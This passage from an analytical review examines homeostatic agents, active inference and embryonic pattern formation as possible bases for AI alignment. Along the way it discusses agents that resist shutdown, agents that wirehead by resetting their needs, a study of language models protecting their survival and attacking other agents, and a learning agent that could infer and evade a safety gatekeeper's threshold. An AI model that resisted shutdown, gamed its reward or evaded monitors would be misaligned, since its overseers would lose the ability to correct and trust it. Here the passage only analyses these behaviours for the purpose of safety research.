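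The bounded goal helps here because all possible precautions together are worth at most 0.09, so a small penalty is enough to rule them out. Supporters expect the agent's other needs to provide that penalty, since building a fortress takes time away from meeting them. But an agent that can write software could write a second program that has no other needs and use it to build the fortress. The drive formula doesn't discourage this unless the designer finds a way to penalize the agent for what the second program does.

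Two homeostatic agents with the same set points can differ in whether they resist being switched off, depending on how their reward is calculated from their drive, *D*. Suppose an agent gets no reward after it is switched off. If its reward is the fall in *D*, it has nothing to gain by continuing once all its needs are met, since *D* can only go up and come back down. If it is still thirsty, it can gain up to 9 more, so it has a reason to resist. If the designer instead sets the reward to 10 − *D* at every step, each further step near the set points yields about 10, so the agent has a strong reason to stay on.

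### Several needs at once

Dulberg and colleagues tested two ways of building an agent with competing needs. The agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. Its four internal levels started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 a step, and it had 30,000 steps to learn. One version used a single neural network and the combined drive. The other used four smaller networks, one for each need. Each network scored the possible moves by how well they served its need, and the agent usually took the move with the highest total score. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

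The single network could hold its levels near the set points, but it benefited from a long initial period of random exploration. The modular agent did as well with almost none, perhaps because pursuing one need takes an agent to places that matter for another. Halfway through, the experimenters fixed the fourth level at 20 so that neither agent could change it. Over 50 runs, the modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single network let them drift and did not clearly recover.

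The drive formula may be part of the problem. A level stuck 15 above its set point adds 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root, which makes the drive at least 225. Relieving a one-unit shortage of water then brings a reward of about 0.002, compared with 1 if nothing were stuck. The rule that stops an agent from trading one need for another may therefore also leave it with little incentive to meet its other needs when there is one it can't meet. The modular agent avoids this because each network has a separate drive. Both versions were homeostatic, so the experiment didn't test whether such agents are safer than ordinary maximisers.

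*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could pursue homeostatic goals stated in words. Pihlakas had earlier worked with Pyykkö on grid-world benchmarks for homeostatic and bounded goals, but in BioBlue there is no grid, and the model is given only a few numbers each turn. In the main test, two resource levels drifted at random by a few units, and the model chose how much of each resource to consume. It then received the new levels and a reward that was lower the further they were from target in either direction. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each did 10 trials of 100 turns.

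Both models largely succeeded when they had only one level to manage. With two, they often drove one far past its target and neglected the other. In one trial, GPT-4o mini was 287 units over target on the second level by turn 28. It then raised its consumption by 5 units on most turns, consumed 325 units on turn 99, and finished almost 11,000 units over target. In another trial, it managed both levels for about 40 turns before it began to overconsume.

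In a further test, the models had to divide 10 units a turn between two goods with diminishing returns, where an even split is best. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units roughly evenly until turn 11, then put everything into the first good and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint about balance helped but did not prevent every failure. The models did better in a harvesting test with food that grew back. One model ate somewhat too much and the other too little, but neither wiped out the supply.

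Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that language models revert to unbounded maximisation, but they also suggest that the models copy their own recent actions. A model that answers "10, 0" for 90 turns in a row fits both explanations. The paper gives no overall failure rates, and both models it tested are small and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. No one had trained either model on homeostatic rewards. The tests show that describing the goal in a prompt wasn't enough for these models, even though a one-line program, "consume whatever is missing", would have done well at the main task.

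### An agent that can reset its own needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether agents would still cheat for a reward that has a ceiling. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They earned a reward for finishing and for relieving their needs to explore, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5, and the drive was the sum of their squares, so relieving them could earn an agent at most 0.75. In some runs, an action that otherwise did nothing reset all three needs to zero. Using it was a form of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal.

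71 of 80 agents learned the task without the reset action, but 2 of 80 learned it when they had the action. In a second task, all 20 agents learned without the action and none of 20 learned with it.

The agents failed even by the standard of their own reward. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75, while one that reset once or twice and also reached the goal would earn at least 1.46 on each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked. The agents instead kept their needs low and otherwise behaved almost at random, probably because the reset removed the signals that would have guided them through the task. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success to 20 of 20, but a penalty of 0.01 restored it to only 3 of 20. Proving that a reward is bounded therefore doesn't rule out a learning agent exploiting it.

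In Metoyer's first task, agents with needs and no reset action succeeded in 20 of 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for agents rewarded only for finishing. But needs that never grew back worked about as well as needs that did. The benefit seems to have come from rewarding the agents for intermediate steps such as picking up the key, which a designer could do without homeostasis.

### Making one agent's need count for another

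Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, looked for conditions under which homeostatic agents would help each other. Their simplest simulation has two agents, only one of which can reach food. At each step, that agent either eats the food or passes it to its partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance per step of dropping to low, where it stays until the agent eats. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

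In one condition the agent with food could see its partner's energy level. In another it couldn't see the level, but half of its partner's drive counted as its own:

*D* = *D*(own) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

A third condition combined the two, and a fourth had neither. Yoshida and Man ran each condition 20 times. The agents learned to share only in the conditions that coupled their drives, and seeing that a partner was starving made no difference alone. Agents that had coupled drives and could also see their partner's state gave food more selectively, when the partner needed it.

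In a later version, the agent had to carry food along a row of five squares and infer its partner's energy from an outward signal, like a facial expression. It learned to read the signal by practising on its own. Pairs survived for about 350 steps when the agent only inferred its partner's state, about 2,150 when their drives were coupled, and about 2,800 with both inference and coupling.

The designer put the partner's interests into the coupling formula, which is a weighted sum of both agents' interests. Any reward-seeking agent given that sum would have a reason to share, so homeostasis doesn't produce the helping. The uncoupled agents' failure also depends on how the reward was defined. Letting a partner starve ended the run for both, but because the only reward was for a fall in drive, the survivor lost almost no reward when the run ended early. If the agents had been rewarded for each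 step they survived, even a selfish one would have had a reason to feed its partner.

The experiment makes a vague idea precise by representing "empathy" as a coefficient of 0.5, and setting it to zero removes the sharing. This resembles stress sharing between cells, in which one cell's stress spreads to its neighbours. To apply the idea to people, a designer would need a measure of human need, and a person's needs are much harder to read than a simulated energy level. The agents could learn to read each other because both produced their signals in the same way, which isn't true of a person and a machine. If the AI relied on outward signals, it could also lower its own drive by getting people to look content.

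### A calming controller for chatbots

Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, applies the vocabulary to language models that become heated or defensive when users provoke them. A small model rates each user message for intensity *I*, from 0 to 1, and for tone *v*, from −1 for hostile to +1 for friendly. A simple program then updates a number called "arousal":

arousal ← arousal + *g* × *I* × max(0, −*v*) − *d*

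The program keeps the result within fixed limits. When arousal is high, or a single message is hostile enough, it instructs the main model to respond to the evidence and ignore the emotional charge. It also lowers the randomness of the model's replies where it can. Sharma doesn't publish the values of *g* and *d*, but suppose they are 0.5 and 0.1. A message with *I* = 0.8 and *v* = −0.5 then raises arousal by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Four such messages raise it from 0 to 0.4, and four apologies bring it back down.

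Sharma tested the controller on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, and had each of the four judge all the replies, giving 16 combinations of model and judge. The controlled replies were calmer in 15 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. Sharma had announced beforehand that success meant all 16, and reports that the result fell short. On a five-point scale, the average improvement ranged from 1.48 for Gemini, the most reactive model, to 0.10 for GPT-5.5, which was already calm.

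Sharma compared the controller with the same models without it, but hasn't yet compared it with a fixed instruction to stay calm, and describes this as the most important next experiment. An early practice run suggests why. A software fault kept the tone ratings from reaching the controller, so it never reacted to hostility, but the replies still met the criteria for success. The calm default instructions and lower randomness were apparently enough.

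Sharma's main evidence for homeostasis is that arousal rises during an attack and falls after an apology, with all four models. But the formula guarantees this whenever the small model rates the messages correctly. Gubernaut's arousal is a running tally of the user's hostility. The controller never measures how calm the replies are, so it works more like a heater that responds to the weather outside than a thermostat that measures the room. Ashby's law of requisite variety doesn't rule out such a simple controller, because many different calm replies are acceptable. Calm is also only a small part of alignment, because a model can stay calm while helping with fraud.

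### Needs as a source of self-preservation

A system with needs has to keep itself going to meet them. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for signs of self-preservation in eight language models, using a grid world inspired by Sugarscape, a well-known simulation of agents that compete for resources. They told each model in the prompt that moving used energy, that it would die when its energy ran out, and that it could share energy with other agents or kill them for theirs, but they didn't tell it to survive.

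In one experiment, eight models were instructed to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. On a safe path, seven of them always complied, and GPT-4o-mini did so half the time. In another version, the prompt included a warning that the path crossed poison and that they would die soon after stepping on it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in 33% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 83%, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 100%.

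Models that avoided the poison may still have been obeying the instruction to fetch the treasure, since a dead agent can't fetch it, as in Russell's coffee example. The three models that always complied advanced only 6.7 squares on average, compared with 13 to 14 on the safe path, which suggests that they died on the way. If so, the models that refused were no less successful at the task. A better test would let the agent reach the treasure before dying, so that survival and the task conflicted.

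In another experiment, two agents with little energy and no food nearby could attack each other. GPT-4o did so in 83% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five never did. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt cut GPT-4o's rate to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami take this drop as a sign that the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, but it could equally show that the model's behaviour depends heavily on the story in the prompt. They also count an agent giving energy away or reproducing to its own detriment as survival-oriented, so few behaviours could count against their claim.

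The energy levels existed only in the prompt, so the study doesn't show what would happen if developers trained needs into a model. But it suggests that a designer who adds an energy level and a risk of death to an agent's instructions should check whether the agent starts to protect itself at the expense of its task.

Masumori and Ikegami also see an opportunity in self-preservation. They suggest that if agents depend on society for resources, cooperating with people will become the best way to survive. A more extreme version, which has circulated online, would give an AI the single drive of keeping its own processor temperature, memory use and error rate within limits. A person would control its supply of computing power and release more when the AI was helpful. The AI would supposedly evolve alignment to survive.

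Every set point in this design concerns the machine's own condition, and nothing in it measures alignment. Yoshida and Man had a measure of the partner's need, so they could show that their uncoupled agents didn't share. In this design, the only signal about human interests is the person's decision to release more computing power, which is an ordinary reward for approval. An AI could get that power by helping, by appearing to help, or by finding another supply. A first test of the idea would be to give the AI all the computing power it needed, unconditionally, and see whether it kept helping.

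## The free energy principle and active inference

A homeostatic agent needs someone to list its set points. Karl Friston's free energy principle is broader in scope, describing perception, learning and action as the reduction of a single quantity, variational free energy. The formula comes from statistics, and an example with only two possible states can show how it works.

### Free energy with two states

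Suppose a robot has to judge whether a door is open or closed, and starts by giving each a probability of 50%. Its sensor beeps 80% of the time if the door is open and 20% of the time if it is closed. The sensor beeps. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the door is open is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The bottom line adds up every way in which the beep could have come about. This is easy with two states but often impossible with billions. Variational inference avoids the sum by starting with a guess, *q*, and adjusting it to lower the free energy:

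*F* = Σ *q*(*x*) ln( *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*, *o*) )

Here *x* is the hidden state (open or closed), *o* is the observation (the beep), and *p*(*x*, *o*) is the probability that the robot's model gives to both together. The same quantity splits into two parts:

*F* = Σ *q*(*x*) ln( *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*) ) − Σ *q*(*x*) ln *p*(*o* | *x*)

The first part, complexity, measures how far the guess has moved from the starting probabilities. The second, inaccuracy, measures how badly the guess accounts for the observation.

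| Guess that the door is open | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Ignoring the beep is exactly as bad here as jumping to certainty. The minimum, 0.69, is −ln 0.5, the "surprise" of a beep that had a 50% chance of occurring. Free energy can't fall below the surprise, and equals it only when the guess is correct. Machine learning researchers use the same quantity with the sign reversed and call it the "evidence lower bound", so nothing so far is specific to living things.

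### Expected free energy

An agent choosing an action can't yet observe the result, so it has to rely on the observations it expects. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) defines the expected free energy of a plan as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the states the plan is expected to lead to and a "preference" distribution, which encodes the states the designer wants. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty of the observations in the expected states.

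Suppose the robot can open or close the door and always succeeds. Its designer wants the door open and encodes this as a preference of 80% for open and 20% for closed. A new sensor always gives the same reading when the door is closed, but gives one of two readings at random when the door is open. Opening the door then has a risk of ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 and an ambiguity of ln 2 = 0.69, for a total of 0.92. Closing it has a risk of ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 and no ambiguity, so the robot opens the door.

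With a weaker preference of 60% and 40%, opening the door scores 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.20, and closing it scores 0.92. The robot closes the door, which its designer wanted open, because its readings will be clearer that way. Supporters value expected free energy for balancing goals against curiosity without a separate bonus for exploring, but the balance still depends on numbers that somebody has to choose.

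The principle doesn't settle whether an agent should be curious. De Vries derives the formula from ordinary variational free energy by adding "epistemic priors", which favour informative states. Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, describe an alternative by Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, the "free energy of the future". Its information term has the opposite sign, so it favours plans that would change the agent's beliefs as little as possible. Both versions are consistent with the free energy principle, so an engineer can't use the principle to choose between them.

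### Markov blankets

The principle applies to systems that have a Markov blanket. In probability theory, this is a set of variables that makes two other sets independent once its values are known. If a submarine's crew can learn about the sea only through sonar and affect it only through the engine and rudder, then the sonar and the controls form a blanket between the crew and the sea. Once we know the sonar readings and the control settings, we learn nothing more about the sea by finding out what the crew believe.

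Markov blankets in this sense are very common, even in systems that nobody considers agents. In a row of dominoes, once we know whether the fifth one fell, knowing about the first four doesn't help us predict whether the last one falls. The fifth domino is therefore a blanket between the first four and the ones after it.

Writers on the free energy principle often use "Markov blanket" in a stronger sense than the statistical one, to mean a physical boundary, such as a cell membrane, that separates an agent from the world. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues call the statistical notion a "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the physical one a "Friston blanket". They argue that the mathematics supports only the first, and that the second requires further assumptions about what agents are. This seems right, because the blankets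 we find depend on which variables we put in the model, while a membrane exists whichever variables we choose.

### The principle, the theories and the machines

The word "active inference" covers several kinds of claim, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

The free energy principle is a mathematical argument. De Vries lists three assumptions: a system's states change through a regular tendency plus random noise, their long-run probabilities stay constant, and the system has a Markov blanket. He concludes that the internal states and actions tend to move towards more probable combinations, which means they tend to reduce surprise.

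A marble in a constantly shaken bowl also returns to the places where it spends most of its time. Surprise is minus the logarithm of probability, so we can say that the marble reduces surprise, but this only restates that it rolls back down. To explain perception, Friston and others add the interpretation that internal states encode beliefs about the outside world. De Vries is clear that the dynamics don't require this interpretation. An observer supplies it, much as an observer supplied the thermostat's beliefs in the later version of the good regulator theorem.

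A process theory also specifies the mechanism. For example, it might claim that the firing of particular neurons encodes a probability and that the connections between them change according to a particular equation. Such a theory can be wrong about the brain even if the principle is mathematically sound.

An engineered active inference agent is a program that calculates free energies because someone programmed it to. If it plays a game well, we learn that the design is good for that game, but not that brains work the same way. A proof of the free energy principle wouldn't make the program play any better.

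### Is there anything to refute?

In a 2018 interview, Friston compared the free energy principle to the principle of stationary action in physics. He said that the free energy principle can't be falsified and that one can only ask whether a given system conforms to it. On this view, experiments test models people build with the principle. This position is reasonable for a theorem, but critics have questioned both the proof and whether the systems of interest meet the theorem's assumptions.

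*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai, 2021) gives counterexamples to the central result as Friston originally stated it. It also finds that different papers define the Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways. Even if two things affect each other only through a third, the third may not be a blanket between them. Suppose the weather warms a wall and the wall warms a room. A heat wave yesterday may have left the room warm, and it also makes hot weather today more likely. A warm room is therefore evidence of hot weather today, even after we have measured the wall's present temperature.

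Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in the same year that the critique concerned an early formulation, and discussed what conditions the couplings between states must meet for the argument to work. De Vries still wrote in 2026 that the blanket condition ensures that internal and external states don't affect each other directly. That inference also fails without extra assumptions.

Miguel Aguilera and colleagues, in *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?* (2022), studied simple systems with linear equations and found that the principle's assumptions held only for a very narrow range of settings. The systems that qualified lacked the asymmetry between sensing and acting that is typical of living things. They also objected to a step that treats the change in a system's average state as if it depended only on the present averages, when it can depend on the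 system's history. Conor Heins and Da Costa replied by working out exactly when limited coupling produces a blanket. They made the principle more precise, but they also conceded that limited coupling doesn't guarantee a blanket.

The philosopher Mel Andrews argues in *The Math Is Not the Territory* (2021) that the free energy principle is a modelling framework with no empirical content of its own, and that both admirers and critics go wrong when they treat features of the mathematics as discoveries about organisms. Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston replied in 2022 that the principle is openly a model of systems that behave as if they were modelling their surroundings, and that using it this way doesn't confuse the model with the systems it describes.

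The reply is fair, but it removes most of the support the principle could give an alignment proposal. If the principle describes how any qualifying system behaves, it describes harmful systems too. An AI that kept itself running by deceiving its operators could conform to the principle. Someone who says that an AI will be safe because it minimises free energy has to specify the particular model and preferences that would make it safe.

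### Predicting how neurons learn

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, tested a process theory on living cells. They grew neurons from rat embryo brains in dishes fitted with 64 electrodes. A computer generated two hidden signals that switched on and off at random, then mixed them into 32 streams of electrical pulses. Half of the streams followed the first signal with 75% probability and the second with 25%, and the other half did the reverse. Separating the two signals resembles telling two voices apart at a party. Each of the 100 sessions repeated the same sequence of 256 stimulations, one per second.

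Over the sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first signal and others mainly to the second. Isomura and colleagues modelled this with a simple network whose equations are equivalent to reducing variational free energy. In the model, a neuron's firing threshold encodes the probability, before any evidence arrives, that a signal is on. Changing this probability from 50% to 80% or 20% disrupted the model's learning. Drugs that made the real neurons more or less excitable also disrupted their learning.

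They then fitted the model to the first 10 sessions and predicted the other 90. The error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the model predicted more than 80% of the neurons' responses in the final session. The review article *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls this the most direct evidence yet that cultured neurons perform this kind of inference.

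If the drugs had left learning intact, or the connections had changed along a path the model didn't predict, the result would have counted against this account of these cells, though not against the free energy principle. Isomura and colleagues accept that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, so they made predictions about sessions they hadn't used to fit the model.

The figure for connection strengths is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers inferred the connections from the recordings, using the same model that made the predictions, rather than measuring them directly. The responses are better evidence, but because every session used the same stimuli, the model should be compared with a much simpler forecast, such as one that assumes each neuron keeps responding as it did in session 10. The reported results don't include that comparison. In familiar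 terms, the model's learning rule strengthens connections when the activity at both ends coincides, with a correction that keeps overall activity in bounds.

### Agents built on active inference

Engineers can test more directly whether active inference is useful by building agents that use it and comparing them with reinforcement learning. Summarising earlier work in *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) write that active inference "has not delivered major practical gains" in state-of-the-art reinforcement learning.

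The best-known recent attempt is *AXIOM* (2025), which introduced an agent that learns simple video games from the screen image. The agent divides the image into objects, sorts them into types, and builds a library of straight-line motions such as falling or sliding. It also learns which encounters between objects change their motion or earn a reward. To choose a move, it simulates many futures and picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

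Its developers compared it with two strong reinforcement learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games, allowing each system only 10,000 steps of play. Five of the games show the range of average total scores, where higher is better:

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without the information term | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
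| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |

AXIOM's results show a gain in learning speed. It had a higher average score than both BBF and DreamerV3 in six of the ten games, tied with the better of them in two, and did worse than both in Drive and Cross. It was also smaller, with at most 1.6 million parameters against 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

It is less clear that active inference explains AXIOM's advantage. Removing the information term, which makes the agent explore, raised the average score in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Without that term, AXIOM learns a model of the game and uses it to plan for reward. Its advantage more likely comes from built-in assumptions about objects and how they move. Its competitors had to learn how objects behave from scratch. AXIOM's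 developers also designed the games to consist of single-coloured objects that move in continuous paths and occasionally collide, which matches those assumptions.

Akgül and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, testing an agent with and without a component derived from active inference on 19 simulated robot control tasks. The agent used distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole range of rewards that might follow an action instead of just the average. They ranked the methods by final score, with 1 as the best. The agent's average ranks in the three groups of tasks were 1.6, 1.5 and 2.0 with the component, and 2.0, 2.6 and 3.8 without it.

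So the component passes the baseline test. But Akgül and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't calculate expected free energy or give information a separate value. In ordinary terms, the component learns how uncertain each forecast of reward is. The theory seems to have helped the researchers find a good modification that engineers can now use without it, just as the physics of cooling metal led to simulated annealing.

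Agents that stay closer to the textbook version of active inference are still tested on very simple tasks. Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026), in *JAXbounce*, note that earlier agents of this kind played games like Pong on grids as small as 5 by 6 squares. In their new test, an agent slides a bat to meet a single falling ball in continuous space. In the hardest version, with clean images, an agent that saw images of 16 by 16 pixels caught 83% of the balls, but with 64 by 64 pixels it caught only 33%. A typical configuration evaluates its model about 4.5 million times per trial. Kaul and colleagues compared an agent given the positions directly with a simple controller that calculates where the ball will land, but they didn't include a reinforcement learning agent. They also left out the information term in their main experiments because the agents already knew how the ball and bat moved.

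De Vries makes a different case for active inference, based on a robot's need to act on time with limited power and unreliable sensors. He proposes building the robot as a network of small calculations that pass messages to each other and all reduce free energy. Someone could interrupt such a network at any moment and still get a usable answer, so its performance should decline gradually as the battery runs down. This would be valuable if true, and researchers could test it by comparing the robot with a conventional one on the same falling power budget. De Vries illustrates the idea with a robot football team but presents no benchmark results.

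### Free energy as a measure of risk

Walters and colleagues apply the free energy principle to AI safety. They propose a "gatekeeper", a program that watches an AI system, simulates what the system is about to do, and intervenes if the risk is too high. The people affected state their preferences about outcomes, and the gatekeeper hides these from the AI so it can't learn to exploit them.

The risk at each moment is

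risk = E[−ln *p̃*(outcome)] ± (1/*β*) × information

E is the average over the simulated futures, and *p̃* is the preference distribution, which gives desirable outcomes a high probability. The plus or minus sign depends on whether one uses the free energy of the future, which penalizes information, or expected free energy, which rewards it. Walters and colleagues recommend the first for safety-critical uses and the second for work such as research, where exploring is useful. Their "cumulative risk exposure" is the sum of the risk over future steps, with later steps counting for less.

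They suggest deriving the preferences from a loss *L*, a number that says how bad an outcome is:

*p̃*(*L*) = e^(−*βL*) / *Z*

*Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large *β* means that people care strongly about avoiding losses.

They tested the idea on a simulated motorway with 24 cars. Half were background traffic, and the other 12 could drive in a "Hotshot" style, with tailgating and aggressive lane changes, or a "Defensive" one. The loss combined each car's speed, its collisions, how close it came to other cars, and how fast it approached them. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, ten steps ahead, and averaged its risk estimate with those of nearby cars. It switched its car to Defensive when the average rose above 2.2 and back to Hotshot when it fell below 1.8. The gap between the two thresholds keeps a car from switching rapidly back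 and forth.

Walters and colleagues ran each arrangement 1,200 times. For the first half of the run, crashes were about as rare with gatekeepers on all 12 cars as with 12 permanently Defensive cars, but they then became more common. The cars with gatekeepers also kept much of the Hotshot speed, and at around step 25 their average loss was well below that of either fixed style. With gatekeepers on only four cars, crashes were slightly less common than with none.

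The experiment used an ordinary risk measure, so choosing one from the start would have given the same results. With the preferences above, −ln *p̃* is *βL* + ln *Z*, so its average is *β* times the expected loss, plus the constant ln *Z*. Walters and colleagues then dropped the information term, reasoning that the gatekeepers could see everything relevant in the simulation. They acknowledge that the result is "identical to time-discounted expected utility", a standard measure in economics and reinforcement learning. They expect the full formula to be useful when gatekeepers have incomplete information, but this experiment doesn't test that.

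Another ordinary measure, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, might be safer than expected loss. Expected loss treats a certain loss of 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100 as equal, and neither would trigger a threshold of 2.2. Averaging the worst cases, as financial regulators have long done, would distinguish them. Walters and colleagues note that people who want fewer crashes can raise the penalty for a collision. This would help, but the safety would then come from choosing the right penalty. Averaging over neighbours can also hide a large risk. If one car has a risk of 6 and its four neighbours each have a risk of 1, the average is 2, which is below the threshold, so no car slows down.

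The experiment suggests that a monitor that looks ahead can beat two fixed driving styles. It didn't test whether such a monitor would beat a simple rule such as "drive defensively whenever another car is close". The gatekeepers also had an accurate simulator of the traffic and a loss function that was correct by assumption, and getting those is the hard part for most AI systems. A gatekeeper needs an elaborate model of the world to simulate the future, although Walters and colleagues contrast their approach with safety proposals that require one.

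Hiding the preferences from the AI is the part of the proposal most relevant to alignment, but the car experiment couldn't test it because the cars followed fixed rules and didn't learn. A driver that learned could estimate the threshold by noticing when the gatekeeper intervened. It might then find manoeuvres that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe. A useful next experiment would train such a driver against the gatekeeper in fog, and compare the full free energy formula with plain expected loss and with a measure of the worst cases.

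## Pattern formation in embryos and the goals of cells

Developmental biologists have given both untestable and testable explanations of how an embryo gets the right parts in the right places. In the 1890s the German biologist Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a sea urchin embryo just after its first division. Each cell grew into a complete but smaller larva. Driesch reasoned that nobody could cut a machine in half and get two whole machines, so development must depend on something non-physical. He called it entelechy and held that it guides an embryo towards its finished form.

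Driesch's entelechy was compatible with every result. When a separated cell grew into a whole larva, a defender could say that entelechy had restored the form. In comb jellies, where a separated cell grows into only half an animal, a defender could say that entelechy was weaker. The idea could not be used to predict which animals would recover, or how many parts an embryo would form and how far apart they would be.

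### How a uniform tissue becomes striped

The mathematician Alan Turing gave a different kind of answer in *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952). He supposed that chemicals, which he called morphogens, react with each other and diffuse through a tissue. He showed that an even mixture can be unstable, so small random disturbances grow into a pattern. This is surprising because diffusion normally evens out concentrations, as when a drop of ink spreads through water. *Do Turing Patterns Provide a Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis?* gives the mechanism's modern name, diffusion-driven instability.

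In 1972 Alfred Gierer and Hans Meinhardt described the version that is easiest to follow. An activator increases production of both itself and an inhibitor, which suppresses the activator. The inhibitor spreads much faster than the activator. Where there happens to be slightly more activator, it builds up into a peak. The extra inhibitor made there spreads outwards and keeps the activator low in the surrounding area. Another peak can form only beyond the inhibitor's reach, so the peaks end up regularly spaced.

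Let *u* and *v* be the amounts by which the activator and inhibitor exceed their uniform levels. For small disturbances in a well-stirred mixture,

rate of change of *u* = *au* − *bv*

rate of change of *v* = *cu* − *dv*

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive. If the chemicals diffuse at rates *D*ᵤ and *D*ᵥ, a pattern forms when three conditions hold:

*a* < *d*

*bc* > *ad*

*aD*ᵥ − *dD*ᵤ > 2√( *D*ᵤ*D*ᵥ(*bc* − *ad*) )

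The first two conditions mean that the stirred mixture returns to balance after a disturbance. The third means that diffusion upsets this balance. If *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 3, *d* = 2 and *D*ᵤ = 1, the first two conditions hold, and the third requires *D*ᵥ to be more than about 7.5.

We can see why by following a single ripple. Diffusion flattens a ripple at a rate proportional to the chemical's diffusion rate, *D*. If the ripple's peaks are about 9 units apart, the flattening rate is half of *D*. If *D*ᵥ is 16, this flattening lowers *a* from 1 to 0.5 and raises *d* from 2 to 10. Then *ad* is 5, more than *bc*, so the second condition fails and the ripple grows. The inhibitor leaves the peaks too quickly to suppress the activator. If both chemicals diffused at a rate of 1, *d* would rise only to 2.5 and the ripple would fade.

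With *D*ᵥ at 16, only ripples between about 7 and 22 units long grow. The spacing therefore depends on the reaction and diffusion rates, whatever the size of the tissue. The theory is testable because it rules out patterns from an activator and inhibitor that spread equally fast, and implies that a growing animal whose pattern is still active should gain stripes instead of stretching the ones it has.

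### Sixty years of tests

In the 1980s geneticists found that separate stretches of DNA switch on individual stripes in the fruit fly embryo, whose seven stripes had looked like an ideal example of a Turing pattern. Chemists produced the first clear Turing pattern in a laboratory gel in 1990. In 1995 Shigeru Kondo and Rihito Asai reported that as a young marine angelfish doubled in length, new stripes appeared between the old ones, keeping the spacing about the same. In another species, the fork in a branching stripe moved along the body like the slider of a zip, leaving two stripes behind it, as it had in their simulation.

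Kondo and Asai hadn't identified any chemicals, and a resemblance between a model's stripes and an animal's is weak evidence for the mechanism because many processes produce stripes. Ball (2015), in *Forging patterns and making waves from biology to geology*, notes that Turing's paper has influenced even geomorphology and criminology, where the patterns have nothing to do with morphogens. In zebrafish, later researchers found that pigment cells act on each other partly through direct contact and long thin projections. Turing's mathematics can still describe such a system, even though he proposed diffusing chemicals rather than contact between cells.

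Experiments on mice gave stronger evidence because the researchers changed the pattern on purpose. In 2012 Rushikesh Sheth and colleagues started with mice that had extra digits because they lacked the gene *Gli3*, then removed more and more copies of certain *Hox* genes. The digits became more numerous, thinner and more closely packed, as they would if the *Hox* genes controlled the spacing of a Turing pattern. In 2014 Jelena Raspopovic and colleagues proposed that the molecules responsible were Bmp, Wnt and Sox9. Their simulation of a growing limb reproduced what happened when they blocked Bmp or Wnt signals in real tissue. Their network has three parts, one of which, Sox9, stays inside the cells, whereas the textbook Turing model has two chemicals that both diffuse.

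Researchers identified a well-supported candidate for the molecules that pattern the digits in a mammal's paw sixty-two years after Turing's paper. His proposal was testable from the start, although nobody yet had the tools for the decisive experiments, whereas entelechy would have remained untestable even with better tools.

Conrad Waddington's landscape took about as long to become a model. In 1957 he drew a developing cell as a ball rolling down a hillside of branching valleys, each leading to a different type of cell, such as muscle or nerve. The picture was compatible with any outcome because nobody had measured the hills. In 2022 Meritxell Sáez and colleagues exposed mouse stem cells to various combinations of signals, counted how many cells became each type, and fitted equations for a landscape that changes shape with the signals. The fitted landscape could predict what proportion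 of cells would take each path, so experiments could show it was wrong.

### Flatworms with two heads

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, describes groups of cells as pursuing goals, such as building a body of the right shape. Some of the best-known experiments from his laboratory use planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. A fragment normally grows a head at its front end and a tail at its back end.

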